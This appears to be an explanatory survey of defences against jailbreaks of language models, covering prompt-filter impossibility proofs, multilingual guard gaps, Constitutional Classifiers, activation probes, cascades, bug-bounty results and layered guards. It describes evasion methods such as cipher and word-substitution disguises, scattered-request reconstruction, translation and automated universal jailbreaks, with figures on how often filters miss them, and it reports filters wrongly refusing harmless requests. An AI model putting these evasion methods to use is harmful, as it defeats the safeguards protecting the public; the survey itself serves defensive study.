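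The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that many innocent prompts are possible. It also assumes that the filter can't use the model's internal workings to check a prompt. Ball and colleagues also prove versions for slower filters, including any that run in polynomial time, the standard definition of efficient computation. But those versions require the model to help the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a public key and holding the matching private key.

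These results don't show that GPT-4o, or any other model in use, would behave like the one in the proof. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial before someone exploited them. Their example is a 2016 attack that stole over 60 million dollars through a flaw in Ethereum contracts. That is a reason for caution, but not evidence about how often a filter will miss a real jailbreak. A poem or a story also differs from a time-lock puzzle because a filter far weaker than the model could still understand it.

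The theorem shows that no efficient prompt filter works for *every possible* model. It leaves open whether a good filter exists for a particular model that people use, so the paper's conclusion that external filters can't make AI systems safe is broader than the theorem supports.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check answers, even when the filter has more computing time than the model. In that proof, whether an answer is harmful depends on a puzzle hidden inside it, so the result has little bearing on answers that a knowledgeable person could recognise as harmful by reading them.

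*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that if a model can apply any reversible code the user describes, and the user may know how to reverse it, then any harmless-looking answer could be a forbidden answer in code. A filter that must treat a text and its coded version alike would therefore have to block every answer or allow every answer.

The proof assumes that the model applies the code without mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues note that real models often make errors, although access to a code interpreter could help. The proof also assumes that the filter judges the answer without knowing which code the user has in mind, but an exchange classifier may be able to identify the code from the conversation.

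Glukhov and colleagues state that this theorem does not cover input filters. For those, they rely on Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour belongs to a forbidden class. A request can contain a program, so no filter can judge all such requests correctly.

Strictly, Rice's theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. They cite virus detection as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice. But virus scanners are useful even though they can't classify every program. An input filter can similarly classify most requests correctly and block those it can't interpret, though this produces more false positives.

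*Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) provides practical evidence of a gap between filters and models. It tested 14 input filters on 4,000 attack prompts and reports measurable limits on computing resources beyond which the filters fail but the main models do not. Unlike the proof by Ball and colleagues, these attacks did not require a specially built model.

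The large difference between Llama Guard and o3 on the code disguise also fits the idea that capability matters. But the two filters also differ in training and in how readily they flag text, since o3 has a higher false positive rate. Sabadin and colleagues ran a better test by comparing two sizes of the same guard model in 11 languages.

### Little-used languages

A translated request is still plainly worded, so it tests whether a filter can detect harm without familiar vocabulary. Models themselves were once highly vulnerable to such requests. In a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach, cited by Sabadin and colleagues, translating harmful requests into little-used languages raised their success rate on a widely used model from under 1% to 79%.

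The paper's own tests compared PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model with 7 billion parameters, and two versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion. They measured how well each model ranked hateful statements above harmless look-alikes, with 1 meaning perfect ranking and 0.5 meaning chance. The scores for native speakers come from yes-or-no labels, so the comparison slightly favors the guard models.

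| | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Individual native speakers | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The larger Qwen3Guard scored only slightly better than the smaller one in Arabic and Hindi. Across the other nine languages, including English, the larger model averaged 0.81 and the smaller one 0.65. At its normal setting, the larger model missed 9% of the hateful statements in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi.

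Arabic and Hindi are both widely used, and PolyGuard's developers trained it on both. Writing Hindi in Latin letters is also common. So a form of language can be ordinary for its users and still be unusual for a filter. However, these tests used hate speech, so the figures can't be read as detection rates for jailbreaks. Two of the three researchers also work for a company that builds moderation systems.

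Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) isolated the effect of language more directly in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*. They tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent's next tool call is safe, which is a different task from filtering prompts. They translated the user's request and left everything else unchanged, including the proposed action. As a control, they made a trivial change to the spacing.

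Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation into French changed the verdict in 1.5% more cases than the spacing change did, and translation into Amharic did so in 4.4% more. One guard with 9 billion parameters detected 7.4 points fewer attacks when the request was in Amharic. Several larger open models instead blocked more harmless actions, by up to 5 points. Rewording the request in English, for example in a terse or casual style, had less effect than translation. These were ordinary rewordings, so the result doesn't show how the guards would handle verse or code.

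The leading commercial models gave nearly the same verdicts across languages. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash also gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the user's request, so it was judging only the action and its context. Its consistency is therefore little evidence of how well it understands other languages.

Developers have tried to extend filters to more languages without collecting examples in each one. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages by similarity and trains a small classifier on translated examples from 13 major ones to try to cover the rest. On *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, every family of guard models scored highest in English. *SEALGuard* (2025) describes a harmful prompt that a guard blocked in English but passed in Lao.

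A harmful request that a filter misses is dangerous only if the model answers it, and recent models have become much better at refusing in languages other than English. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older multilingual test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe answers in little-used languages was within one percentage point of the rate in major ones. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of 61 configurations of closed models were more vulnerable in English than in little-used languages.

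Translation alone is therefore a much weaker attack on these models than it was in 2023, even when a small guard in front of them still performs badly. An operator who pairs a small guard with an older or less multilingual model has less protection, because the same translated request may get past both.

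## How output filters and exchange classifiers work

A person who disguises a request usually still wants a readable answer, so an output filter can catch harm that an input filter missed. This happened with requests disguised as code in tests by Xin and colleagues.

An output filter also depends less on whether its developers anticipated how a request would be disguised. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one filter for requests and another for answers, then tested both on jailbreaks that used techniques missing from the training data. The output filter did better on these unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. The researchers suggest this was partly because the answers still looked much like those in training, even though the requests were new. They also suggest that the new disguises tended to confuse the model, and that its muddled answers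 may have looked more suspicious. If the second explanation is right, part of the filter's advantage came from catching answers that would have been of little use to an attacker.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic named their system after its constitution, a written list of rules that describes categories of permitted and forbidden content. A model without refusal training writes example requests and answers for each category. The developers then translate and paraphrase the examples and apply known jailbreak techniques to them, so that the filters also learn from unusual phrasing. More kinds of transformation generally made the filters more robust. Unlike Llama Guard and other general guard models, these filters cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

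After each token the model writes, the output filter estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The system can't take back text that the user has already received, so a late detection still leaks information. In a test on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, a judge model rated 117 of the interrupted answers (1.17% of all attempts) as already containing harmful information.

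The surrounding software also has to stop a flagged answer promptly. During one test, a programming error let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter flagged an answer. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found this error.

Anthropic's tests concentrate on universal jailbreaks because building a weapon takes many steps, and an attacker needs reliable help with most of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple calculation. Suppose that an unguarded model gives someone a 95% chance of completing each step. With the filters, they assume a 60% chance of getting equally good help and a 40% chance of getting partial help, which gives only a 50% chance of completing the step. The average chance per step is then

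0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

If the chance of completing each step falls from 95% to 77%, the chance of completing all 50 steps falls from about 8% to about 2 in a million. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker gets only one try at each. A real attacker could ask follow-up questions and correct mistakes, as the researchers acknowledge, so the true reduction could be far smaller.

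The first large test was a *red-teaming* programme, in which people deliberately try to break a system. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered ten weapons-related questions. The researchers estimate that 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours on it (90% confidence interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400). No jailbreak in the 113 reports answered all ten questions, even at half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype they tested also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, which made it too restrictive for normal use.

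Sharma and colleagues also ran a sample of the participants' prompts through the same model with different protections. With refusal training alone, the attack success rate (ASR) was about 14%. Adding the input filter reduced it to 2%, and adding the output filter as well reduced it to 0.5%. The output filter blocked three quarters of the successful attacks that the input filter had missed, but this lowered the ASR by only 1.5 percentage points. It might have blocked many more on its own, since the input filter had already stopped most of the attacks. The 14% starting rate was low because participants had often changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filters. Even a model with no refusal training gave sufficiently detailed harmful answers only 16% of the time.

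A later version was much less restrictive. On synthetic jailbreaks about chemical weapons, it cut ASR from 86% to 4.4%. Its refusal rate on Claude.ai conversations was 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's, and it required 23.7% more computation. The 4.4% figure is probably somewhat too low, because the researchers chose the filters' thresholds partly by how many attacks from their own jailbreak dataset the filters caught.

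In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system that blocked questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. For the first five days, no participant got the system to answer all eight test questions. Four participants succeeded over the next two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline.

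An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, an advantage a real attacker would lack. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged throughout, whereas in normal use it could have updated them after noticing an attack. Even so, the public succeeded in a week, while nobody had succeeded in two months against the prototype that refused 44% of traffic.

### Why an answer can look harmless by itself

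The successful strategies in the public test included using ciphers and replacing dangerous terms with innocent ones. Both can defeat a filter that checks only the answer. Suppose a user asks for a travel plan that replaces each city's name with a fruit. The answer might describe going from the apple to the pear by way of the plum. Anyone who has seen the request can recover the route, but the answer alone looks like nonsense about fruit.

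*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls this class of attack *output obfuscation*. It includes metaphors, riddles and substituted words. Some forms, such as Base64 text, can be decoded without the request by any filter that knows the encoding. The harder cases use a code that exists only in the conversation.

A second class, *reconstruction attacks*, targets the input filter. The attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a longer, apparently innocent text, and the model puts them together. An attacker can combine the two classes so that the input filter misses the scattered request and the output filter misses the disguised answer. The 2025 system was vulnerable to this combination because its filters checked the input and output separately.

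### Checking the answer together with the conversation

The 2026 system replaces the separate filters with an exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt alone, as an input filter would. Then, as the model generates its answer, the classifier checks each new batch of tokens together with everything before it. In the travel example, it would check the route together with the list of fruit names.

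The same design helps against reconstruction attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that these attacks often became detectable once the model started to answer, because it reassembled the scattered pieces in a form that resembled ciphers from the filter's training. They gave the answers to their existing input filter, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, and didn't need to train a new kind of filter.

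However, replacing both filters with the exchange classifier increased the compute used for filtering by about 50%, because the older output filter was a smaller model.

### A cheap first stage

To reduce the computing time this takes, Cunningham and colleagues built a *cascade*, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more. The first classifier can be oversensitive because it doesn't refuse anything itself, so a false alarm uses some extra computing time but doesn't block the user.

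In the two-stage version, the first classifier was about a third of the size and cost of the second, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second classifier on an exchange costs 1 unit, the average cost per exchange is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, so reducing the second stage's compute would save little. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Newer models and better engineering in the second stage accounted for a factor of 3 of that reduction, and the cascade accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

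A cascade can also miss attacks that a single strong classifier might catch, because the second stage never receives an attack that the first stage misses. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their earlier tests. This protects well against similar attacks, but it can't guarantee that the first stage will flag a new kind.

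*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind cascade that detects requests to carry out cyberattacks and uses a slightly different rule. Its cheap first stage accepts or rejects a request when it is confident and sends only uncertain cases, about 8%, to a language model. The cascade made fewer weighted errors than either stage alone, although the error bars were wide and overlapped. It cost about a fiftieth as much as using the language model for every request.

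### A probe on the model's activations

The first stages in the final Anthropic system and the Google system are *probes*, small classifiers that take the main model's *activations* as input, rather than separate language models. Activations are the long lists of numbers that every layer of a language model produces at each token, which the model uses to calculate the next token. The model computes these anyway, so a probe can reuse them with almost no extra computation.

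Cunningham and colleagues use a *linear probe*, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, given the text up to token t, is

p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t from all layers, W is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. On a 27-billion-parameter open model from Google, such a probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token. Even a separate 4-billion-parameter filter model would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

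Scores for individual tokens are noisy, and a single high score could stop a harmless answer. During training, the researchers therefore average the raw score z_t = W · ψ_t + b over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −4. Without averaging, the probe would put the probability of harm at more than 99.9%. The averaged score is −3.25, which gives a probability of about 4%. If all 16 tokens score 2, the average is 2 and the probability is 88%. Averaging thus favours sustained evidence over a single spike. In testing, a window of about 16 tokens worked best.

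When the probe is in use, it replaces this average with an *exponential moving average*:

s_t = α × z_t + (1 − α) × s_(t−1)

The number α, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly old scores lose influence. The system needs to store only the previous value s_(t−1), not the last 16 scores.

Each training exchange has only one label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score every token. If a harmful and a harmless exchange begin with the same innocent conversation, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout that shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's error in proportion to e^(z̄_t/τ), with the constant τ set to 1 in their main tests. Tokens with low scores then have almost no weight, so the probe can treat the innocent beginning as harmless with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange has a large weight,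 so training strongly discourages it.

They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. With each filter set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats, the attack success rate against the probe was about 1.4%, nearly as low as against a filter based on the much larger Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging the two filters' scores lowered the rate further, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two ordinary filters. However, these were recorded attacks that nobody had designed to fool a probe. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the Haiku filter did.

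The final system uses the probe as its first stage. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second filter, then combined the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Anthropic claims that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal activations. But the probe that Kramár and colleagues at Google selected missed 9% of short, plainly worded requests for cyberattacks, and 42% of such requests when another model had rewritten them as part of a narrative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to act as a filter, also missed 9% of the plain requests but only 21% of the narrative ones. Google's probes checked only inputs, and on a different subject, so the figures don't transfer directly to Anthropic's system. They suggest, though, that unusual phrasing can change a model's activations enough to hide a request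 from a probe.

Kramár and colleagues also found that a probe's accuracy depends heavily on the method of averaging. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks placed in very long texts, because thousands of harmless tokens diluted the signal. A version that took the highest value of a moving average missed only 2%, but it wrongly flagged 14% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The probe they selected, which used short windows and a more complex calculation, missed 3% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged about 1% of the long harmless prompts.

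The impossibility results of Ball and colleagues don't rule out a reliable probe, because a probe uses the model's internal workings.

### How much the vulnerability counts can prove

Anthropic compared four systems by paying people to attack them. Participants tried to get the systems to answer eight weapons-related questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it obtained answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The intervals in the table are calculated from the counts, assuming that vulnerabilities were found independently and at a constant rate.

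| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The exchange classifier's vulnerability rate was less than half that of the separate filters, but it is based on only two vulnerabilities. If the two systems had been equally vulnerable, chance would still have produced a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The difference between the final system and the two-stage cascade is even weaker evidence of a real improvement. At the cascade's rate, the final system's 198,000 attempts would have produced one vulnerability or none almost half the time.

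Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate filters. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 4% or 5% of the time. This is some evidence that exchange classifiers are more robust, but there is hardly any evidence about which version is best. The uncertainty is greater than these calculations suggest because attempts aren't independent, since one person may send thousands of variations on the same idea.

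Other conditions also changed between the tests. The separate filters protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems Claude Opus 4, and the final one Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. Some of these changes probably made vulnerabilities easier to find, which would make the cascade look worse than it was. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the protected model matters little compared with the filter, but they did not use the same model in every test.

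The time needed to find an attack did not rise consistently from one system to the next. Four jailbreaks of the separate filters produced answers to all eight questions at half detail or better, and participants estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. The only such jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours. Participants spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. Nobody in that programme found a universal jailbreak.

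### Blocked exchanges per million

The final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or 500 per million, during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025 to January 2026. At the 2025 rate of 0.38%, the filters would block 3,800 exchanges per million beyond those the model refused by itself. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop.

The two figures aren't directly comparable. The 0.38% was an increase of 19 refused conversations in a sample of 5,000, which Anthropic reports wasn't statistically significant. The 2026 paper gives a better comparison. Its own version of the older design, with separate filters, refused 0.073% of real traffic, or 730 exchanges per million. The single exchange classifier refused 380 and the two-stage cascade 360. By this measure, the final system refused about a third fewer exchanges than the older design but more than the two-stage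 cascade, which has no probe. The final system's main advantage is that it needs about an eighth of the cascade's computing power and adds only around 1% to the cost of running a large model.

The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries that the system flagged, although Anthropic calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries. Some of the flagged queries may have been real attempts to get help with weapons, so the number of wrongly blocked exchanges could be below 500 per million.

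These rates are low partly because the filters cover a narrow subject. Most people never ask about anything close to chemical or biological weapons, and the filters aren't designed to stop a jailbreak that asks for help with fraud or harassment. The errors probably affect mainly people who study the subject or work in it. Sharma and colleagues found that the 2025 filters increased refusals more noticeably on harmless chemistry questions than on general traffic.

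### What a disguise costs the attacker

Even when a disguise gets past a filter, it may leave the model less able to help. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures this loss as the share of an unrestricted model's accuracy that disappears after a successful jailbreak:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without the jailbreak

Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Both disguises split up the request and obscured the answer. Without a disguise, the model answered 74.2% of the questions correctly. Its score fell to 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with the other. These relative drops, called jailbreak taxes, are about 56% and 34%. Each question has four options, so 32.3% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

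The first disguise would therefore help an attacker who needs correct instructions much less than its success as a jailbreak suggests. But the difference between the two disguises worried the researchers, because it meant other disguises might get past the filters and preserve even more of the model's ability.

Newer models appear to lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to several Claude models and tested the models on five sets of science questions. For each jailbreak they used the best of ten prompting methods, as a determined attacker might. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%.

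Much of the difference seems to come from how well each model can decode ciphers. Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 couldn't, and models that decoded a cipher tended to answer the question correctly. Accuracy also fell more on tasks that required reasoning than on those that mainly tested memory. Across all models, it fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and by 12.0% on a test of biological knowledge. The large losses that Cunningham and colleagues reported therefore came from an older model on one of the tests where disguises lower accuracy the most.

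Zhu and colleagues also tested jailbreaks against Anthropic's latest deployed classifier, using 25 harmful biology prompts. Most almost never got past it. Some complex ciphers succeeded 52% to 92% of the time, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that Davies and colleagues introduced in 2026, passed the classifier on 92% to 100% of the prompts, depending on the model, while reducing accuracy by less than 5%.

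The 92% rate comes from only 25 prompts, 23 of which passed, so the true rate could be as low as about 75%. Passing the classifier also doesn't prove that the model gave a harmful answer. But the researchers work at Anthropic, so they had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its safeguards. They recommend that developers not rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that it is safe to release.

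### Attackers outside the bounty programme

The bounty results had already proved an unreliable guide to what skilled attackers could do. An earlier abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for the 2026 ICLR conference, described the two-stage cascade as production-grade. It reported that no attack in more than 560,000 queries had obtained answers to all eight questions as detailed as an undefended model's. The full paper repeats this result but adds in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks of the same system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

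When Anthropic announced the final system in January 2026, it similarly said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. It based this on about a third as many attempts as the cascade had faced. By May, Zhu and colleagues were describing Boundary Point Jailbreaking as the strongest universal jailbreak against deployed safeguards. Anthropic designed the bounty tests, chose the questions and graded the answers, and most participants worked by hand. The test results are good evidence that the filters make weapons-related jailbreaks slow and difficult to carry out by hand, but not that the filters can withstand an expert with an automated attack.

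## Whether several layers protect better than one

Developers often combine several defences so that a harmful request has to get past all of them. This helps more when the defences miss different attacks. A second filter stops no additional attacks if it misses every attack that the first one missed.

### What independent layers would achieve

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, 1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. With five such filters, 1 in 100,000 attacks would get past them all.

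Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two filters that check the same input. If p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses,

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are uncorrelated, the share of attacks that gets past both is the product of the two rates, 1%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, that share rises to 5.5%. The second filter still stops nearly half of what the first one missed, so it can be worth adding, but it helps much less than multiplying the miss rates suggests.

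False positives add up across layers, because any single layer can refuse a harmless request. Five independent filters that each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests would together block 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, of them. The total is lower when the filters' errors are correlated, because more of the wrongly blocked requests are the same ones.

### Testing combinations under fixed budgets

Luo and Han measured how combinations perform in practice. They sorted their 19 attacks into five groups and gave every attack in a group the same number of queries to the target model. The budget was 5 queries for attacks that impose a style of answer or a persona, 15 for strings of text optimised on another model, 36 for disguises such as code or translation, and 80 for attacks in which a language model writes the prompts. A request counted as jailbroken if any query succeeded, so the equal budgets kept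 an attack from looking stronger than others in its group just because it had more tries.

They ran the attacks on six undefended models and kept five strong attacks. They dropped the persona group, whose attacks did worse than plain requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Adaptive and DSN use optimised text, though Adaptive, despite its name, used a fixed prompt in these tests. Refusal restricts how the model may word its answer. SequentialBreak hides a harmful request in a series of harmless ones, and ReNeLLM is the rewording attack that Xin and colleagues also used.

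The 15 defences were input guards, output guards and changes to the prompt. Before testing security, Luo and Han measured how much each defence or combination lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions. At each stage, they kept the best four of each size. They tested these against the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, two older models that the attacks defeat easily, and then combined the preferred defences across stages. This kept the experiment manageable, but it could have excluded a pair of defences that works well only in combination before anyone tested it.

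### Predicted and measured protection

Two of the output guards were Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, a similar open guard model. Both read the request along with the answer, so they worked as exchange classifiers. On average, Llama Guard alone cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 67.0% and WildGuard alone by 70.8%. These are relative reductions, but the drops in percentage points are similar because the undefended ASR averaged 96%.

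Each guard alone left 33.0% and 29.2% of the original attack success rate (ASR), respectively. If the guards were independent, using both would leave 0.330 × 0.292 = 9.6%, a reduction of 90.4%. The pair actually left 16.3%, a reduction of 83.7%.

The input pair was OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Meta's Prompt Guard 2, an earlier version of which flagged every request in the tests by Xin and colleagues. This pair alone cut ASR by 82.3%, and the output pair alone cut it by 83.7%. If the two pairs failed independently, using both would cut ASR by 97.1% (1 − 0.177 × 0.163). The measured reduction was 94.6%, so nearly twice as many attacks succeeded as expected.

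The four guards together still did far better than any one of them. The shortfall doesn't prove that the guards missed the same prompts, because averaging over different attacks can alone produce a shortfall. If two guards both stop every prompt from one attack and none from another, each has an average reduction of 50%. Multiplication predicts a 75% reduction for the pair, but the pair also achieves 50%.

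The GPT-3.5 results show how much the attacks differ. The prediction in each row is the product of the shares of the original ASR that remained with each guard.

| Attack | No guard | Llama Guard | WildGuard | Both, predicted | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 100 | 4 | 12 | 0.5 | 3 |
| DSN | 94 | 17 | 20 | 3.6 | 11 |
| Refusal | 92 | 3 | 6 | 0.2 | 2 |
| SequentialBreak | 100 | 97 | 60 | 58.2 | 55 |
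| ReNeLLM | 95 | 41 | 35 | 15.1 | 9 |

Doing this for each attack on both models and averaging the results gives a predicted reduction of 83.6%, almost exactly the measured 83.7%. So the gap from 90.4% comes mainly from SequentialBreak, which often got past both guards.

The close match doesn't show that the guards are independent within each attack, because errors in both directions cancel out. Against DSN, the pair let through three times as many requests as predicted. One possible reason is that both guards pass the same mild requests, while the judge still counts the answers as harmful. Luo and Han suspect that a few of the test requests no longer fall under current safety policies.

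The pair did better than predicted against ReNeLLM, probably because of the repeated tries. Suppose each guard independently misses 10% of tries and the attacker gets ten. Each guard alone would fail at least once in about 65% of attacks, and multiplying the two guards' rates predicts that 42% of attacks would get past the pair. But an attack succeeds only if a single try passes both guards, which happens on 1% of tries, or in about 10% of ten-try attacks. Multiplying the guards' average reductions is therefore only a rough test of whether they fail independently, especially when the ASR counts the best of many tries.

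### Blind spots that layers share

Adding more guards of the same kind did little against SequentialBreak. With all four of the tested output guards, the attack succeeded on 50% of requests to GPT-3.5, compared with 55% with the pair. Averaged over all five attacks, the four guards cut the attack success rate by 87.6%, less than the 97.3% expected if they were independent.

Adding guards at a different stage helped more, but they didn't catch everything the first guards missed. The input pair alone reduced SequentialBreak's success rate on Vicuna to 19%. The rate was 20% with the output pair added, so the output guards stopped almost nothing that had passed the input guards. They helped much more against ReNeLLM, whose success rate was about 50% on both models with the input pair alone and 4% with both pairs. ReNeLLM disguises the request, but the answer is apparently plain enough for an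 output guard to recognise.

The 94.6% figure for the four guards is approximate. The input pair alone stopped every Adaptive attack, yet the table lists an attack success rate of 3% after the output pair was added. Adding guards that can only block text can't raise the success rate, so the two figures must reflect some other difference between the tests.

A weak layer can be valuable if it stops attacks that another layer misses. The perplexity filter cut the average attack success rate by only 19.2%, and almost all of that came from the DSN attack, whose success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 94% to 2%. Prompt Guard missed most DSN attacks but caught every Adaptive and Refusal prompt. Together, the two filters cut the attack success rate by 69.6%, more than the 62.8% expected if they worked independently.

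*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern in screening actions that an AI agent proposes to take. The test included 560 harmful actions. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors were independent, the two together would have missed 1.1%, but they missed 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. One of the judges was also paired with a list of 174 text patterns, which missed 13.4% by itself. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

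Using judges from different companies hardly helped, perhaps because different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Some actions are also harder to judge, and Yang could not determine how much of the overlap in the judges' errors came from this difficulty and how much from similarities between the models.

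Improving one layer doesn't guarantee that the combination improves. When Yang added rules for cloud services to the pattern list, the list's miss rate fell by a fifth. But a stack of the list and three judges caught exactly the same actions as before, because the judges had already caught the additional actions that the list now caught.

These results don't prove that pattern lists and language models are independent. The 1.3% comes from only seven missed actions, and the list missed 53% of harmful actions in a set from fields it was not written for. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the checks, and an attacker who knew the patterns could avoid them.

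### Adding instructions to the prompt

The prompt changes that Luo and Han tested reduced attack success much less than the guards did. A *self-reminder*, which tells the model to answer responsibly, cut average ASR by 18.1%. Showing the model examples of refused requests cut it by 12.1%. DPP and RPO, which append optimised text, each cut it by about 2%.

The self-reminder worked much better in one case than the averages suggest, reducing DSN's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 94% to 3%. On Vicuna, DSN still succeeded 59% of the time, and the reminder had almost no effect on SequentialBreak or ReNeLLM on either model. An instruction to behave responsibly does little if the model doesn't treat the disguised request as harmful.

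The order of the changes also mattered. Giving the examples before the reminder cut ASR by 30.5%, the best result for any change to the prompt, while the reverse order cut it by 21.9%. Putting the examples first also lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 13.9%, more than any recommended combination of guards did. Multiplying separate results can't capture these effects, because each change alters the text that the next layer receives.

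Adding the reminder as an extra layer to the output pair left the average reduction unchanged at 83.7%, but adding it between the input and output pairs raised the reduction from 94.6% to 96.7%.

All these methods add text around the request without changing it. SmoothLLM, which alters the characters in a prompt, failed the screen for answer quality, and the study did not include paraphrasing. The weak results therefore don't show whether rewriting a poem or a disguised request in plain prose would help.

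### Newer models and harmless requests

Luo and Han tested three of the combinations on two small 2026 models to check whether they worked beyond Vicuna and GPT-3.5. They used 200 harmful requests, most of them new, and 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The ASR figures below are averages over the five attacks.

| Defences | ASR on GPT-5.4-mini (%) | ASR on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
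|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 76.5 | 0 and 0 |
| Prompt Guard and WildGuard on the input | 4.4 | 14.2 | 1.2 and 1.2 |
| The input pair and output pair described above | 0.3 | 3.8 | 8.0 and 7.2 |
| The same input pair, a self-reminder and three output guards | 0 | 3.3 | 7.6 and 8.0 |

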